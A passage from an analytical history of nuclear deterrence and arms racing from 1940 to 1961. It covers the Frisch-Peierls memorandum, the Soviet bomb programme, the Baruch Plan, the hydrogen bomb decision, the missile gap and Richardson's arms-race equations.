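
### Deterrence before there was a bomb

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls argued for building an atomic bomb as a deterrent. They wrote that no shelter would protect a city against a German bomb and that the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted production to start at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, because it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have one. They doubted that Britain could decently use such a weapon, given how many civilians it would kill. Rotblat gave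 much the same reason for joining the work, saying he thought that only the prospect of retaliation would stop Hitler.

This argument was for deterring use of the bomb, and its immediate effect was to speed up development. A counter-threat has to exist before the weapon it answers, so two states that reason this way will both build, even if neither wants to strike first. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes the argument as anticipating mutually assured destruction. In 1940, however, deterrence was not mutual. Hitler had no bomb to be deterred from using, and the Allied programme could not have deterred him from anything because it was secret.

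Nobody tried to deter Germany from developing a bomb. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and a threat of attack means little to a government that is under attack anyway. Instead, they tried to deny Germany heavy water for its reactor. Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers struck the Norsk Hydro plant in 1943, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the plant's remaining heavy water to Germany. These attacks delayed the reactor but could not stop a bomb project, because Germany had decided against one before the first attack succeeded.

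### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** Hahn and Strassmann were civilian chemists, and outsiders when they made it, since no government yet had a fission programme. Hahn did not remain one: in September 1939 he attended the German army's first conference on uranium. The refugees who turned the discovery into a practical proposal also began as outsiders.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** Scientists approached the American government in March 1939 and the German, British, French and Soviet governments in April. The Japanese army took it up in 1940.

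3. **What did it prove?** The papers of 1939 proved that uranium splits and releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable. They did not prove that a bomb was feasible. The strongest evidence for that before 1945 was the secret British work of 1940 and 1941, and it reached Washington by agreement and Moscow by espionage.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** Small research programmes answered the discovery. Britain and the United States moved towards production because they also believed in a German bomb, for which they had little evidence beyond the published physics and German interest in uranium and heavy water. The Soviet Union had better information about its rivals, and resumed its work in 1942 partly because of it.

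5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** From neither. The states that declined an industrial effort did so because of time, cost and technical doubt. The hope of deterring a German bomb was a reason to build one, and when the weapon was ready, in July 1945, Germany had already surrendered and Japan had nothing to retaliate with in kind.

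## Hiroshima, the Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb, 1945 to 1955

On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, and radio reports soon spread the news that such bombs worked, including to its rival, the Soviet Union. Four years later American aircraft detected traces of a Soviet atomic test. Within months of learning of the other's bomb, each government ordered a large new weapons programme, the Soviet Union for an atomic bomb and the United States for a hydrogen bomb. But each country had already been working on its weapon, so the news may only have sped up that work.

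### What Moscow already knew

Stalin's government knew a great deal about the bomb before Hiroshima. Its spies had sent it the MAUD report in October 1941. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says nobody acted on the report at first because German troops were approaching Moscow and Lavrenty Beria suspected a trap. Beria, who controlled the secret police and much of foreign intelligence, was suspicious because the material from his British spies was so good. About a year later the report went to Kurchatov, who judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

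Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. He also reported that plutonium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, which Soviet physicists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Shortly before the first American test, other reports gave its date as 10 July 1945 and its expected yield as 5 kilotons, the equivalent of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as expected.

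On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the usual version, in which Stalin replied that he hoped Truman would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary heard Stalin say only thank you, and Stalin's interpreter saw him only nod. According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin said afterwards that the Soviet project would have to go faster.

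Little changed for the next two weeks. The Soviet project had perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May Kurchatov and Beria had asked for 400 more. Stalin kept to his planned date for attacking Japan, although if the war ended first he stood to lose the territory his allies had promised him. After Hiroshima he brought the attack forward by 48 hours, and on 20 August he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

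### Why Stalin ordered a crash programme

The decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all atomic work under a nine-man Special Committee with Beria as chairman. It ordered a search for uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, a new industry to process it, the production of a bomb, and more espionage. Other organisations needed special permission to interfere with the main directorate or ask what it was doing. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, but by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the project, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

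The stolen design cannot explain this decision, because Moscow had most of it before Hiroshima and still kept the project small. It does help explain how quickly the Soviets built the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one fast. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified American documents on the Soviet test, thinks espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

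The Soviet programme needed uranium as well as a blueprint, and the Americans tried to slow it by keeping uranium out of Soviet hands. General Groves had bombers destroy a uranium plant near Berlin, and American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The American efforts delayed the Soviet programme, but Soviet scientists found 100 tons of oxide that the Americans had missed, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors also found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

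Proof that a bomb could work mattered more to the politicians than to the physicists. Kurchatov already believed in the bomb, but Beria trusted neither his spies, who might be passing on disinformation, nor his scientists, who might be mistaken. When the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched American tests three years earlier whether this one had looked the same. Hiroshima was stronger evidence than a spy's report or a physicist's opinion because nobody could have faked it.

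Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, writes that Stalin took the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive him of gains in the Far East and to give Washington the upper hand in the postwar settlement. Stalin thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away, but he worried about having to bargain in the meantime with the only government that had the bomb.

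These causes are hard to separate because they arrived on the same day, and the end of the war added another by freeing people and factories. According to the model from the first section, the Soviet Union should already have been building a bomb, since it knew its rival was building one and its best physicist thought it would work. The cost explains why it wasn't doing so before Germany's defeat, but not why Beria and Kurchatov made only a modest request in May 1945, after the German surrender. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, so Hiroshima probably determined the date and size of the Soviet effort rather than whether there would be one.

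### The Baruch Plan

Before the bombing of Hiroshima, the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, recommended telling Stalin that the United States was building a bomb and knew he was trying to build one too. Bohr hoped that governments would see the bomb as a common threat and cooperate. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he shared Bohr's view when he began his research but no longer did by the end, though he still believes that more candour at Potsdam might have left less bitterness. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, Washington and Moscow discussed the bomb with each other only to arrange a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

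The American proposal to that commission began as a report by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator. They wanted an international authority to own or manage dangerous atomic activities everywhere, so that no country would run its own. Truman picked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. According to OSTI, the original deliberately omitted enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. In return, the United States would give up its own bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build any (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

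In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the commission on 14 June that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador Smith (1946) reported from Moscow.

The Americans objected that a ban alone would not protect countries that obeyed it from countries that cheated. Soviet leaders did not want foreign inspectors and managers on their territory. They also relied on the veto, because most of the Security Council usually voted against them. Their main complaint was that the Americans would keep their bombs in the meantime. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

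Moscow changed its position slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of October 1946 in which Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection, but within the Security Council system. Baruch changed his position even less. Time criticized him for treating the slightest suggested change as sacrilege and giving Gromyko three days to agree. It added that a country immoral enough to break the treaty would probably refuse the punishment too. At the end of December the commission adopted his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them.

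A compromise over the veto might not have helped, because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the Americans still had bombs, and if the agreement later collapsed, only the Americans would know from experience how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would disarm before anyone could check that other countries were not arming. Probably neither government wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept. Gromyko said some forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. In terms of the stag hunt, Stalin had already defected by committing to build a bomb ten months before the talks began.

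### What the American monopoly deterred

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. It did not deter the Soviet Union from developing a bomb or make Stalin more accommodating. American diplomats went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping to find him readier to compromise, but he became more stubborn. He told his colleagues that the Americans and British would go on trying to intimidate them if they thought it worked.

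The Berlin blockade was the most severe test. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city. The following month Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe. These planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, so they served only as a signal. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have contributed to his decision not to stop the airlift by force, but the airlift's success is enough to explain why he ended the blockade.

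The threat was also smaller than the public imagined. According to figures the American government later declassified, the stockpile held 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway infers from fragmentary Soviet evidence that planners in Moscow similarly expected that American bombers would do great damage but the Soviet army would still advance.

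The bomb may have prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, as is often claimed, but this is hard to show, since Stalin ruled an exhausted country and there is little sign that he wanted such a war. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet policy more cautious about war and less willing to compromise, because any concession might look like fear. The bomb also gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949.

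### Why nobody attacked the Soviet programme

A monopoly is the obvious time for a preventive attack. Gentile, a military historian, describes the idea as widespread in the United States after the war, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first violated a strong American ideal. The loudest calls came in 1950, when the monopoly was over but the American lead was still enormous. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that the country should consider a "war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson after he offered to carry out an attack if ordered. Time's *Background For War* reported that Truman put a stop to such talk by officials.

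Besides raising moral objections, a preventive attack could not have been limited to the Soviet atomic programme, because American intelligence knew too little about it. The CIA opened mail and studied bills of lading, but most of the work stayed hidden. An attack would therefore have meant war against the whole country. The war plan of December 1949 was for a long war in which the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and the Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, then have to fight their way back, much as they had in 1944 and 1945. The threat of such an invasion could therefore deter an attack before the Soviet Union had the atomic bombs to do so.

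Preventing a Soviet bomb also did not seem urgent, because in 1948 and 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for one. A government that believed this could put off an unpleasant decision for years, but by the time it learned the estimate was wrong, the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb.

### The test of 29 August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. The US Air Force had recently begun routine flights to look for radioactive debris. On 3 September a weather plane carried filters from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found that the filters were radioactive. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

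The Americans sent up more planes and warned the British, who sampled the air north of Scotland. The US Navy found fission products in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. Scientists worked out from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium, and they dated the explosion to within a day or two. Truman (1949) announced it on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came nearly four years before mid-1953, the CIA's most probable date, though less than a year before mid-1950, which the agency had called possible. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate in a paper issued three days before Truman announced the test. The agency's director then told Congress that the error was only "a few months". The test was twenty months behind the Soviet government's own schedule.

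Burr writes that the Soviet leaders did not know the Americans could detect a test, and had wanted secrecy so as not to give them a reason to speed up. Once the test became known, they tried to create the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947. Their worry was justified, because the test led the American government to pursue the hydrogen bomb, even though it did nothing to prove that such a weapon was possible. The test also shows the effect of news about a rival more clearly than Hiroshima does, because it taught the Americans nothing about whether atomic bombs worked.

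### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super", uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Adding more deuterium makes a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war without finding a workable design.

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, met at the end of October and recommended against it. But the same report urged the commission to study how to produce more fissile material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

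They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought only a full-scale test could show whether it did. They expected it to devastate hundreds of square miles, an area so large that using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. They did not think an American programme would stop a Soviet one, and they thought that if the Soviet Union used the weapon, retaliation with ordinary atomic bombs would be about as effective as retaliation with the Super. They also thought mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon", and did not want their own country to provide one.

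Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, the other two members present, wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce the weapon too. They argued that such a pledge could work without inspectors, because any country developing the weapon would eventually have to test it and other countries would probably detect the test. Doing without inspectors avoided one of the main Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan, and the detection of the Soviet bomb a few weeks earlier made their argument plausible. Truman's government never made the offer to the Soviet Union.

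The commission itself was divided, as its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told Truman in a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He and two colleagues opposed the weapon, and two others were willing to build it. Lilienthal thought it would not significantly strengthen the atomic stockpile but would persuade much of the world that Americans had resigned themselves to war. Henry Smyth, a physicist, added that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

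Gordon Dean argued that renouncing the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was known, would grant the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. It might also shake confidence in Western Europe and would do no good in the Kremlin. He thought the Soviet government might put off a war if it knew that a single American bomb could obliterate Moscow. He and Lewis Strauss proposed holding secret talks with Moscow first, then developing the bomb if the talks failed and the military agreed. Edward Teller, the Super's most determined advocate, had written to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it.

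As Jervis observed, the two sides in the debate over the hydrogen bomb differed mainly over how much a Soviet lead would matter. Truman also faced pressure from Congress, where members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had returned enthusiastic from a visit to Los Alamos. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would develop the weapon.

The Soviet test also led to NSC 68, a US government paper of April 1950 that called for a rapid build-up of nuclear and conventional forces. The build-up seemed unrealistic until North Korea invaded the South in June. The defence budget then tripled by 1953, which suggests that news of a rival's weapon was not enough to raise spending that much without a war.

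### Did the Soviet Union merely react?

Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb began before Truman's announcement, so the arms race was not a simple chain of action and reaction. Soviet scientists had reported in 1946 that such a weapon was probably possible. In 1948 Fuchs passed on the results of a Los Alamos conference about the Super, and Moscow set up two groups to study designs. Andrei Sakharov, in the group that did not see this intelligence, proposed alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. In the summer of 1949 the leading physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria was preoccupied with the fission bomb and did nothing.

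After Truman's announcement, Beria asked for draft decrees on the hydrogen bomb and its materials. Stalin signed them before the end of February. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the weapon would be difficult and very expensive to build, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

The Soviet Union began research on the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision but started the full programme after it. Even the early research was partly a response to the Americans, because Soviet intelligence had been following Teller's work. The Soviet Union might well have built the weapon if Truman had refused, since the physicists had already made their recommendation and Beria would have returned to it once he had his fission bomb. But Truman's announcement surely made the work urgent. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the competition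 had a "very strong mimetic quality", especially on the Soviet side.

The tests themselves were less effective as signals.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first two-stage device | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Sakharov's layered bomb | about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", the largest of a series in the Pacific | 15 megatons |
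| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first two-stage bomb | 1.6 megatons |

In a two-stage device, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel, which makes yields of many megatons possible. Soviet officials did not know how powerful Mike had been and were not even certain that it was thermonuclear. This counts against the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, because a pledge that only the Americans could check would not have reassured Moscow much in 1952.

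By 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris from nuclear tests, and Soviet scientists recognised the American Bravo test as thermonuclear. Holloway thinks Bravo prompted the search that led them to the two-stage design. They seem to have found it themselves, and for a strong team of physicists, knowing that such a bomb was feasible was enough to work out how to build one. In November 1955 Kurchatov and others told the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans used the same principle, but that the yields of the American tests suggested they did.

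### When both sides could retaliate

The Soviet bomb did not immediately create mutual deterrence. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until December. It had a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and began to produce them in quantity in 1953. American planners assumed a much greater threat. Weeks after the first test, US Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already strike the north-western United States and return, and could reach targets further east on one-way missions.

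Burr argues that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion of South Korea, which began the Korean War. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China. This explanation is more convincing, because Stalin had so few bombs and cited China when he told the North Korean leader why he had changed his mind. When Chinese leaders debated whether to enter the war, those in favour argued that the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own. Truman did not use the bomb, but he had other reasons for holding back. Korea offered few good targets, attacks on China could widen the war, and his allies were strongly opposed.

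By 1954 the Soviet Union could probably strike the American mainland with some confidence. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, says Soviet planes could carry bombs to America by that year, though the same passage misdates the first Soviet atomic test. The Soviet stockpile was then only about a tenth of the American one, but hydrogen bombs made this inequality matter less. In 1953 the American stockpile of about 1,000 bombs had a total yield of some 70 megatons, and the Bravo test alone released more than a fifth of that. If a few such bombs got through, they could destroy the largest cities of either country.

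Leaders on both sides saw this quickly. After reading about Mike, Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in March 1954 that four or five of the latest bombs would obliterate several million people in London. That month the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. Nikita Khrushchev, who had become party leader, later recalled that after his first briefing on nuclear weapons he could not sleep until he decided that nobody could use them.

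At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders over dinner that a country that used nuclear weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". Khrushchev came home encouraged because he now thought his enemies feared him as much as he feared them. Holloway calls the result common knowledge, meaning that each leader knew nuclear war was unacceptable, knew the others knew it, and knew they knew he did. Mutual deterrence against using nuclear weapons thus began in the mid-1950s, when the two arsenals were still very unequal. It did not stop either side from building more weapons, and the two sides soon began competing over long-range missiles.

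### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** A rival government did in both cases, which makes it an outsider to the programme that reacted. Spies gave Moscow much of its information before the Americans revealed anything.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** Everyone learned of Hiroshima in August 1945, but Moscow had known of the project for years. American officials had signs of the Soviet test within days, and Truman told the world on 23 September 1949.

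3. **What did it prove?** Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb worked and that the United States would use one. The stolen documents supplied instructions. The Soviet test proved only that a rival had the bomb.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** Mostly a rival. Stalin responded to what the Americans could do with the bomb as well as to the proof that it worked. Truman responded to a Soviet fission bomb by ordering a hydrogen bomb. In both countries, research on the new weapon had begun before the news arrived.

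5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** It did not stop them from building it. Fear of Soviet armies in Europe helped to discourage a preventive attack during the monopoly. From about 1954, fear of nuclear retaliation gave both sides a strong reason not to use the weapons they went on building.

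## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik was a planned Soviet contribution to an international year of geophysics, but it shocked the American public, as Ryan and Keeley recount in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*. For the next four years Americans argued about a "missile gap", meaning a supposed and dangerous Soviet lead in ICBMs, although the United States was actually ahead.

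### What Sputnik proved

Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to cross an ocean, which mattered because nobody had a defence against a missile in flight. The launch didn't prove that a warhead would survive re-entry and land near its target, or that the Soviet Union had the factories, launch sites and crews for a whole force of missiles. American engineers were already building an ICBM, the Atlas, so they hardly needed proof that one was feasible, but they learned that a rival had got there first.

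The Soviet rocket, which American analysts called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, explains that it ran on very cold fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long and needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The Americans didn't know this, and when they saw the tests continue, they concluded that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely.

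### From one satellite to 500 missiles

A month after Sputnik, President Eisenhower received a secret report from a panel under H. Rowan Gaither. The National Security Council had commissioned a study of shelters and civil defence in April, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the panel covered much more. Its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to attack the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, while it was "almost completely vulnerable". The panel thought the next two years were critical.

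In December the American intelligence agencies estimated in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet Union would have its first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 one year later and 500 two or three years after the first 10. They admitted that 500 was an arbitrary definition of a substantial force. In his chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier prediction that the Soviets would build 500 intercontinental bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

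The first evidence against the forecast was that the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests by August 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the true number had to be much higher. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so six tests were inconsistent with the forecast of 100 missiles in 1959 or 1960. Lanphier was right about the inconsistency, but the CIA's count was correct and the forecast was wrong.

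Khrushchev made the analysts' work harder by exaggerating Soviet missile production. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. He also said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power.

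In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 they had expected. They concluded that it was not running a crash programme, and the intelligence agencies lowered their forecast. The change made critics in Congress suspicious. In January 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, explained that the earlier figures were estimates of what the Soviet Union could build, while the new ones were estimates of what it probably would build. Senators then questioned Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, for hours about why the basis for the estimates had changed.

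The agencies still had almost no evidence. In August 1960 they acknowledged in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range, and that they had based their estimate partly on general reasoning about Soviet strategy. With so little evidence, they disagreed about how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. Dulles favoured a forecast of 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues overestimated the threat because they did not treat the lack of evidence as evidence in itself.

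The missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In October, John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy in the dark until he took office. The Arms Control Association says that Kennedy heard the administration's figures and chose to believe the Air Force's. Eisenhower doubted the gap because the Soviet bombers predicted earlier had not appeared, and he had asked an aide to find out why. He also had photographs from U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. But in August 1958, when Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, warned him of a gap, Eisenhower did not mention the flights, which were still secret.

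The U-2 flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. In August an American CORONA satellite returned film with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that many suspected sites contained no ICBMs and that others were still under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile reported that the missile gap was a hoax. On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. Parkinson and Potter's figures show that even this estimate was too high.

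| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually deployed | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast of February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The first Atlas became operational in September 1959, before any Soviet ICBM. By the autumn of 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. It later built about 1,000 of a newer type, the Minuteman, and a fleet of missile submarines.

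The agencies forecast well once they had photographs. In September 1961 they expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1963, and it had 91. The Soviet Union had built a large missile force, but most of it could not reach America. The agencies confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

### Richardson's equations

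The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, who developed it in the 1930s. Let *x* and *y* be the quantities of arms that two states hold. The speed at which each quantity changes is

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In the first equation, *k* measures how strongly the first state reacts to its rival's arms, *a* measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* measures its grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* measure the same things for the second state.

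The race settles down if *ab* > *kl*, that is, if the product of the two states' restraints (*a* and *b*) exceeds the product of their reactions to each other (*k* and *l*). Otherwise, when both states have grievances (*g* and *h*), their arms grow without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* and *b* are 1 and *g* and *h* are 10. If *k* and *l* are 0.5, each state ends up with 20 units of arms. If *k* and *l* rise to 0.9, each ends up with 100, and if they rise above 1, arms grow without limit. A stable race can therefore still produce very large arsenals, and a small increase in mutual suspicion can make them several times larger.

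Richardson's equations describe what states would do if they did not stop to think, so they leave out decisions. The model in the first section of this report is for working out whether a government would gain by building. Richardson found that his equations fit the military budgets of the European alliances before the First World War remarkably well, but he had only a handful of yearly figures.

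### How far the missile figures fit

The equations fit the missile gap badly if *y* is the true number of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961, and no plausible reaction to four launchers produces a force of a thousand. The fit improves if *y* is the several hundred missiles that American planners expected. But the build-up should then have slowed when the forecast fell sharply in September 1961, and it did not. This was partly excusable, because the planners still expected the Soviet Union to want several hundred ICBMs and thought it could add 100 or more a year from about 1963.

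The Soviet figures are also hard to explain. The Soviet Union fell further behind the United States between 1959 and 1961 but hardly reacted, because its leaders were waiting for a better missile. It later built quickly, and by 1972 it had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, more than the United States. Over fifteen years, the growth of the two forces looks like a Richardson race with a long delay on the Soviet side, but two states following their own plans independently could have produced similar curves.

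Domestic politics explains more of the American alarm. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles and made the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for that money, made the lowest. Officers at the Strategic Air Command went further than the official Air Force position, claiming that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The alarm could also help Lanphier's company win contracts and the Democrats win an election. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but other analysts dismissed their figures, partly because the two services had as much motive to skew them as the Air Force did. British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately from very similar raw intelligence, so the evidence alone does not explain the American numbers.

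Domestic interests also affected the size of the American force. Gresham, writing in a popular history magazine, says that Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted a force to match the Soviet one but had to rely on estimates from General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command. Power pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In Richardson's model, such interests belong in *g*, but that term covers everything except the rival's arms and the cost, so it explains little by itself.

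In *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a CIA official argued that the agency's estimates had contributed to the scare but not caused it. He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public habit of comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. His argument is self-serving but probably right about 1957, since the Gaither panel reported a month before the intelligence agencies issued their forecast of 500 missiles.

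### A force that can survive a first strike

The most influential idea of the period, that a country deters an attack only with the weapons it would have left afterwards, was older than Sputnik. Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had studied how to protect the bomber force in a secret report, RAND (1956). He published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 as "The Delicate Balance of Terror". It challenged most experts' assumption that neither side would dare to attack if both had hydrogen bombs. To deter an attack, a country's weapons must survive the first strike, receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy's territory, get through its defences and still destroy their targets. A large force that fails at any of these steps deters nobody, and it may even attract an attack, because a rival could eliminate the threat in a single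 strike.

American bombers were parked in the open on a limited number of bases, and analysts thought that about 100 Soviet ICBMs could destroy almost all of them. Wohlstetter insisted that comparing the two countries' missile totals missed the point, but Kaplan argues that he still relied on the same inflated forecasts as other analysts. From 1959 RAND received its estimates only from the Air Force. Its analysts tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious, while the Army and Navy expected about 50 by mid-1961. So Wohlstetter exaggerated the immediate danger, but his argument about what deters an attack does not depend on those numbers.

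The economist Thomas Schelling, who also worked with RAND, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how such a weakness could start a war that neither side wanted. He imagined a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

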